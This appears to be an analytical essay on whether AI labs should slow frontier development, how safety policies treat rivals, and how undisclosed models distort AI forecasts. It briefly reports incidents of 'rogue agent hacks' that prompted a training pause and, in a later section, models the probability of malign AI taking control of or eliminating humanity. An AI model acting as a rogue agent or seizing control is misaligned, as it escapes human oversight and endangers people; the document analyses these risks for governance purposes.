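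His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each lab, which Anthropic promised to accept regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wanted to slow the AI race, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. But Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race. OpenAI had made a related point in June, that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

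### Whether a lab should slow down alone

In November, Anthropic slowed down a little without waiting for an agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was for better protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work such as pretraining and reinforcement learning to projects that included alignment.

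*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend its six-week training delay if necessary. Amodei, the company's CEO, called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it to improve later ones.

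Outsiders have trouble telling how much Anthropic gives up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later training anyway. Figures Kaplan published a few days afterwards include a new internal model from November, which fits this suspicion but doesn't confirm it. Another commenter replied that somebody at Anthropic would probably expose a fake pause. The doubt matters because a pause won't persuade rivals to slow down if they don't believe in it.

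The main argument against one developer slowing down by itself is that less careful developers would catch up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not yet happened. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. However, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

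Roger Dearnaley, a third commenter on StanislavKrym's post, used numbers to argue against Anthropic stopping alone. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% when another lab does, and Anthropic has a 50% chance of finishing first, then continuing would raise the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to 70%.

But this calculation assumes that Anthropic's actions don't affect how fast or carefully its rivals work. If its progress makes everyone hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than 10 percentage points, stopping is the better choice. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar criticism in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei hopes that a successful, responsible company will lead others to copy its safety practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that such a company also encourages others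 to race towards superintelligence. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that his approach still works to some extent from second place. Anthropic may therefore have less need to lead than Dearnaley's argument implies.

The possibility that a rival secretly has a powerful AI makes the case for racing a little weaker still. If a rival already has one, Anthropic can no longer be first. With a 20% chance of this, the expected gain from continuing falls from 10 points to 8. Anthropic might still want to catch up so that the rival isn't unopposed, but that is a different reason for speed, and it may not justify the same risks.

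When a lab is more uncertain about its rivals, a short delay also reduces its estimated chance of leading by less. Suppose a lab's best guess is that it leads its closest rival by three months, with a standard deviation of two months. It is 93% sure that it leads, and a six-week delay would lower this to 79%, a drop of 14 percentage points. If the rival is more secretive and the standard deviation is four months, the same delay lowers it from 77% to 66%, a drop of 11 points.

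Labs have already managed short pauses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that summer, and was the second leading lab to reveal such a pause. Anthropic wrote in June that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which lab was ahead. A pause of years would set a lab back much more than one of weeks, and its supporters would have to explain what would stop the other labs in the meantime.

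American labs mention China more than any other rival. Leavy (2026) objects that slowing down would help China in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which leaves room for a delay of weeks but not of several years.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. These questions also apply to a hidden project. A secret Chinese model slightly better than the best American one would be concerning, but it would be a much weaker reason for a crash programme than a secret system that could overpower every rival.

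Slowing down alone for weeks or a few months seems defensible for a lab at or near the front, since the risk of losing its place is modest and it can use the time to fix known problems. A long pause is harder to justify unless other labs join in. Before speeding up because of a suspected rival, a lab should look for evidence that the rival exists. American scientists, for example, spent more than two years racing a German bomb programme that had already been scaled down.

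### What safety frameworks allow when a rival is ahead

Some labs have written their beliefs about rivals into their rules. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. According to Dawn (2026), Anthropic no longer promises to hold back potentially dangerous AI if rivals are close to matching it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, gives another reason for the change. Under the old rules, announcing that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could oblige Anthropic to pause, so it had a reason not to announce it.

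The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has two commitments to delay that depend on competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those past the policy's threshold for automating AI research. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one, it must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that same argument, it must match their level of safety and delay until it does.

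These commitments depend on what rivals have developed or will soon develop, not on what they have released, so a hidden model counts. But if a rival had a hidden model of unknown safety, Anthropic would have neither kind of evidence, and neither commitment would apply. Merely suspecting that a rival has one could have the same effect. If "clear evidence" means being 95% sure that none of four independent rivals will soon have such a model, Anthropic can assign each rival at most about a 1.3% chance of soon having one. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies and will have to use its judgement.

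If Cotra is right that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, the company's duty to delay now depends largely on what it knows about its rivals. The policy also allows it to pause for other reasons, and Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

When OpenAI updated its safety framework in April 2025, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to The Decoder, this is allowed only if the overall level of risk doesn't increase. The text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also covers a rival that has developed such a system without releasing it. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, which would be difficult for a hidden model. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

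Google took a different approach in 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of certain protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. That condition concerns how careful rivals are, so it could apply even if none of them had a better model.

Not knowing about rivals can therefore free Anthropic from a duty to delay, but it leaves OpenAI's requirements in place. OpenAI's rule makes it less likely to act on false rumours, although it may respond late to a real hidden system. Evaluators working inside several labs could make Anthropic's commitments more useful by confirming that no competitor was close to a highly capable model. But they might instead find that one was, which in both race models is the news most likely to make a lab cut corners.

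## What hidden models do to forecasts of AI development

Decisions about how fast to develop AI rest partly on forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, but "arrive" can refer to several events. Suppose a lab finishes training a powerful AI on March 1, 2027, starts using it for research on March 15, announces it on June 1 and releases it on September 1. Someone who had predicted that powerful AI would arrive by the end of April would be right if they meant that it would exist or be in use by then, but wrong if they meant that it would be announced or released.

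Anthropic has a rule of waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The rule deliberately separates the first two dates. A longer wait could also change the order of events. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests letting labs do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Labs would then probably release a model to the public before they could use it for research.

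### What counts as arrival in forecasting questions

Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, has a long-running question about when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced" (Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*). In October 2025, the combined estimate of about 1,800 forecasters was October 2033. Going by the question's title, a general AI system that a lab keeps secret doesn't count.

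Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has the same wording for a lower threshold, but its web address has "publicly known of" where the title has "publicly announced". A convincing leak would make a system publicly known even if the lab hadn't announced it. On another Metaculus question, forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI. A lab could make that claim falsely, or have AGI without claiming it.

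A question on Manifold, another forecasting site, came closer to asking whether a system existed. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* would resolve to yes if somebody had achieved weak AGI "in retrospect by the end of 2025" and industry experts agreed. It's unclear from the wording whether the experts also had to agree by then. If they did, a system that a lab finished in November 2025 and revealed in February 2026 wouldn't count.

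Question writers prefer announcements because somebody can check them. They could instead ask when training finished, but forecasters would then have to wait several years for an answer and trust the lab's records.

Two co-founders of Google DeepMind have forecast when AGI will exist. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis expects AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. He has proposed testing for it by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. A lab could run this test without telling anybody, though it would first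 have to train a special version of its model on old text.

Over such a short period, the probability depends considerably on whether the forecast is about minimal AGI existing or the public knowing that it exists. Suppose that no minimal AGI existed when Legg gave his forecast, and that the chance of one appearing is the same every month until it does. A 65% chance over the 13 months to the end of 2027 is then about 7.8% a month. With a four-month disclosure lag, the public would know by the end of 2027 only if minimal AGI existed by the end of August. The probability of that is 52%, so Legg's forecast could come true and still appear wrong at the start of 2028.

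### How likely a hidden AI is when nothing has been announced

The same reasoning can run in the other direction, from public silence to what may exist now. Say that while no powerful AI exists, there is a 4% chance each month that some lab builds one, and that labs always disclose it exactly six months later. If they have disclosed nothing so far, none existed six months ago. One could have arrived only in the past six months, and the chance that it didn't is 0.96 multiplied by itself six times, or 78.3%. The chance that one exists now is therefore 21.7%. For a monthly chance *h* and a lag of *L* months:

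P(exists now, given no disclosure) = 1 − (1 − h)ᴸ

If a powerful AI would become public three months after it was built, the probability that one already exists is 11.5%. With a nine-month lag, it is 30.7%. These probabilities are the same whether one year or ten have passed without an announcement, because a fixed lag leaves only the most recent months in doubt. The lags measured for Anthropic's internal models in 2026 were three months or less, which would put the probability at 11.5% or below.

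These percentages also depend on the assumed 4% monthly chance, which is high, equivalent to 39% a year. With a monthly chance of 0.5%, or about 6% a year, the result for a six-month lag is only 3.0%. A forecaster who thinks the monthly chance has recently risen should use the new figure, because the calculation covers only the hidden months.

Labs also differ in how secretive they are. If open labs as a group have a 2% chance each month of building a powerful AI and disclose it after one month, and secretive labs as a group independently have the same chance but disclose after 11 months, the probability that an undisclosed powerful AI already exists is 21.5%. That is almost the same as with a uniform six-month lag, but nearly all of it comes from the secretive labs.

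The calculation changes if labs lengthen the lag as their models improve. Suppose they would disclose an AI built today after three months and one built a year from now after nine, with the lag growing by half a month every month. If a year passes without a disclosure, outsiders can rule out only an AI built in the first six months, and the chance that one exists is 21.7%. After two years without a disclosure, they can rule out only the first 14 months, and the chance is 33.5%. A forecaster who still assumed a three-month lag would give 11.5% both times. If labs never disclosed anything they built from today onwards, the chance would reach 38.7% after a year and keep rising.

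Forecasters may not notice the change, because measured lags leave out models that are still hidden. If labs reveal ordinary models after one month but would keep a powerful AI secret for nine, a forecaster using the measured lag would put the probability that a powerful AI already exists at 4%, when the correct figure is 30.7%.

Disclosure lags might also lengthen even if labs do not try to keep their models secret. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the time between starting a project and deploying the product grows as training uses more computing power. But much of that time passes before the model exists, so longer projects do not necessarily have longer disclosure lags.

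### Trends in released models

Many forecasters extend a line through the test scores of released models. If labs release every model four months after building it, the line is always four months behind what labs have built.

For instance, released models might now complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, with that length doubling every four months. (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gave median estimates of 4 and 4.5 months for the doubling time of METR's measure.) At that rate, released models would reach 128-hour tasks in 12 months, after three doublings. But if internal models are four months ahead, they can already complete 32-hour tasks and would reach 128 hours in eight months.

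If internal models can complete tasks of length A × 2^(t/D) at time *t*, and the public sees them after a lag *L*, then released models can complete tasks of length A × 2^((t − L)/D). The lag moves the curve to the right but doesn't change the doubling time *D*. Forecasters can therefore ignore a constant lag if they only want to know how fast AI is improving. They can also ignore it if they are using released models to predict the abilities of later released models, since the lag is the same for earlier and later releases.

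A changing lag also distorts the slope. If labs make three doublings of progress in a year, the true doubling time is four months. But if the lag grows from three months to six over that year, the public sees those doublings spread over 15 months and measures a doubling time of five months. If the lag instead shrinks from six months to three, the public sees them over nine months and measures a doubling time of three months. Labs could seem to be speeding up just because they are releasing models sooner.

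A shrinking lag before release probably explains only part of the speed-up in 2025. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's measure at about 135 days for the year so far, compared with 185 days in 2024. If the internal doubling time had stayed at 185 days, the lag would have had to shrink by nearly three months in less than eight months. A few releases might have sped up that much, but it seems a lot for the whole industry.

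Even a constant lag can mislead when progress changes speed. If the doubling time suddenly falls from seven months to four, outsiders with a four-month lag will see only the old pace for the next four months. By then they will be a full doubling behind, up from a little over half a doubling before the change.

Forecasters can avoid some of this by using measurements from inside labs. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading lab would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their simple version starts from how many times faster AI makes those engineers, and assumes that this number minus one grows exponentially:

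months to wait = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) ÷ (present − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates of a twofold current speed-up, a twentyfold target and a five-month doubling time give a wait of about 21 months, until May 2028. If the twofold figure was four months out of date, the arrival date moves four months earlier. The size of the current speed-up matters much more. METR's measurements ranged from 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought they were too low, and Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an April survey. The wait is 33 months with a speed-up of 1.2 and 13 months with a speed-up of 4.

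### News about the pace of research

A hidden change in the pace of research can affect a forecast far more than a hidden lead of a few months. For example, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

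A few months of inside information led them to move their forecasts earlier by a year or more. They roughly define one milestone, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", as an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all of them expected it in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

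In one method, Lifland and colleagues discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate for November. In the remaining simulations, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Conditioning in this way carries the same risk as it does with the predictive models. The model had given METR's estimate a very low probability, so it might be wrong, and if it is, the few matching simulations are a poor guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues considered several possible errors but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the move to earlier dates doesn't depend on the filtered simulations alone.

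These milestones would still be hard for an outsider to check. They concern how a company would choose between human and AI workers, and a lab could reach one without firing anyone or announcing anything. The forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if labs do slow down that way and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, that won't show the forecasts were wrong.

Some forecasters have inside information that they can't publish. Kokotajlo wrote in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) that private information pushed him towards somewhat earlier dates. By April 2026, his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, though he gave public reasons for that change, such as new results on METR's tests. Readers can't tell how much of a forecast like this depends on evidence they haven't seen, so they might count the same hidden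 progress twice if they move the date earlier to allow for unreleased models.

### If one company pauses

Conditional forecasts estimate what will happen if somebody takes a particular action. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) made one about Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay. He reported that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low.

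The model simulates the leading AI project in three stages. First, AI takes over coding. Then it improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, until it can replace human researchers. In the last stage, it improves itself. Throughout, progress depends on the project's software and its computing power for training and experiments. Since August 2026, the model has also accounted for labs having to train a new AI before they can benefit from most software improvements.

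The estimated delay is so short because research continues while the training run waits. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 23% more out of the same computing power. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same effect for a longer limit on training, where unused improvements build up and a company that later resumes training could return close to its original path. Anthropic mainly loses a few weeks of help from the new model.

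Waiting before using each new model for research has a larger effect because it slows the research itself each time. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent support for it. They say the delay is modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

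All these estimates depend on what other labs are doing. The model centers on one leading project, and an example that Lifland links to for the waiting period contains one American "Leading lab" and one Chinese lab. A delay at Anthropic can postpone the world's first dangerous AI if Anthropic leads, but may postpone only Anthropic's own if another lab does.

If Anthropic would otherwise reach some dangerous capability in 12 months and its nearest known rival in 13, a six-week stop to all of Anthropic's research would delay the first arrival by one month, because the rival would get there first. The stop would have no effect on the first arrival if a hidden rival were only 11 months away or already had the capability. Someone who puts the combined chance of these two cases at 20% should expect an average delay of 0.8 months. This assumes that the rivals don't change their plans in response.

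Forecasters must also specify what kind of pause they mean. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes one in which a company stops its largest training runs and possibly its smaller capabilities research. The company would move staff to alignment and products, and would resume training if other companies failed to pause. The two-to-three-day estimate covers only a delay in pretraining, so it is a poor guide to a pause that also stops research. If the pause ends whenever rivals refuse to join, its length depends on what the company believes about them, so a suspected hidden project could end it early.

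### If the United States stops

If every American lab halted, they would still have foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese labs make much of their progress by learning from American models and algorithms.

A small chance of a hidden Chinese model would barely change the median of this forecast, but it could matter a lot to someone deciding whether to stop. If there is a 90% chance that China needs 12 months to catch up with the US and a 10% chance that a hidden model lets it do so in two, the median is still 12 months. But the chance that the US loses its lead within six months rises from zero to 10%.

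The project argues that the US could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That would require American officials to notice in time. If they relied only on public disclosure, with a four-month lag, they would learn that China had drawn level four months after it happened. Intelligence agencies would probably do better, but a plan to stop for most of a year needs some estimate of how much better.

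Another difficulty is that a decision to stop is itself evidence about the events that led to it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 15% chance that talks with China would produce a well-designed pause if the US decided today that it wanted one and approached China. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, explains that he is imagining the American attitude changing by magic, rather than through the frightening events that would really change it.

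These two readings can give very different probabilities of a hidden AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lab has an alarming secret system, and the US government would stop AI development with a probability of 40% if such a system existed and 2% if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, news that the government had stopped development would raise the probability of the secret system to 69%. If a forecaster imagines the government stopping development for no particular reason, the probability stays at 10%. An official deciding whether to stop development should use 10%, because the decision doesn't affect whether the system exists. An outsider who hears that the government has stopped it should use 69%.

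### Risk estimates built from several steps

Some estimates of AI risk multiply a chain of probabilities, for example that somebody builds a powerful AI, that it is malign, and that it then takes control. The last two probabilities can depend on whether other powerful AIs already exist.

If a single AI has a 20% chance of being malign, and a malign AI has a 50% chance of taking control, the risk of a takeover once somebody builds it is 10%. With two AIs from labs that use unrelated methods, the chance that at least one is malign is 36%, and the risk rises to 18% if a harmless AI does nothing to help people defend themselves. If a harmless AI does help, and this cuts a malign AI's chance of success to 15%, the risk is 6.8%, assuming the chance stays at 50% when both are malign. If the labs use the same methods, so that both AIs are malign or neither is, the risk is 10%. A hidden AI can therefore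 raise or lower the risk, and an estimate is hard to interpret unless the forecaster states how many AIs they assumed.

The number of labs also affects such estimates in less obvious ways. In an example with invented figures, the AI Futures Project considers a regime that limits the chance of an AI takeover to 40% over 18 months of rapid progress. With three leading companies, each could carry a risk of roughly 1% a month. A fourth, hidden company with the same monthly risk would raise the total from about 42% to 52%. To keep the total at 40%, regulators would have to limit each company to 0.7% a month, and they couldn't impose that limit on a company they didn't know about.

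The wording of a forecast's first step can determine whether it includes hidden models. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers the first AIs to cross a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that these AIs would want to, and a 30% chance that, if they don't eliminate humanity, its future is permanently curtailed in some other way. The combined chance of either outcome is 44%. His estimate starts from what an AI could do, so it includes one that the public has never heard of. An estimate that starts with somebody building a powerful AI "in the next five years" leaves out any that a lab has already built.

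If a powerful AI already exists, its record so far is also evidence about whether it is malign. Suppose the prior chance that it is malign is 20%, and half of malign AIs would have caused visible harm by now. If this one has caused none, that chance falls to 11%.

### Which forecasts a short lead affects

Hidden models make little difference to most long-range forecasts of powerful AI, because those forecasts span years and labs are only months ahead of their public models. The table assumes that no powerful AI exists at the start of the forecast period, that its monthly chance of arriving is constant, and that it has a 50% chance of existing by the end.

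| Forecast period | Exists by the end | Public knows by the end (4-month lag) | Public knows by the end (9-month lag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 2 years | 50% | 44% | 35% |
| 5 years | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| 10 years | 50% | 49% | 47% |

In a forecast that looks five or more years ahead, a four-month lag changes the probability by about two percentage points or less, and few forecasters could defend a figure that precise. Alexander gives a 25% chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge work by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045, a range of 18 years. According to the AI Futures Project, Legg has since 2001 given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. A few months' uncertainty about what AI existed in 2001 would have made no practical difference to that forecast.

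Other sources of error are often larger than the lag. Between mid-2025 and October 2025, the Metaculus estimate for weakly general AI moved from February to August 2027. In early 2026, Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change brings the date forward by about six months. He had earlier wondered whether the requirement might be as low as one month or as high as 100 years, a range of about ten doublings, or more than three years of progress at that pace.

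Past forecasts have missed by similar amounts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Some of their error may come from the disclosure lag, since they see a model before the people who score their forecasts do, but a four-month lag can't explain a prediction that came true a year late.

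The sceptic's reply is weaker for two-year forecasts and fails for one-year forecasts. It also fails for forecasts of any length if labs stop disclosing their best models, because the lag is then no longer short, or if the hidden information is about how fast progress has become. By late 2026, some people were making plans on these timescales. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. He argues that in many of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment in time, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. A four-month lag would use up a third to two thirds of that time.
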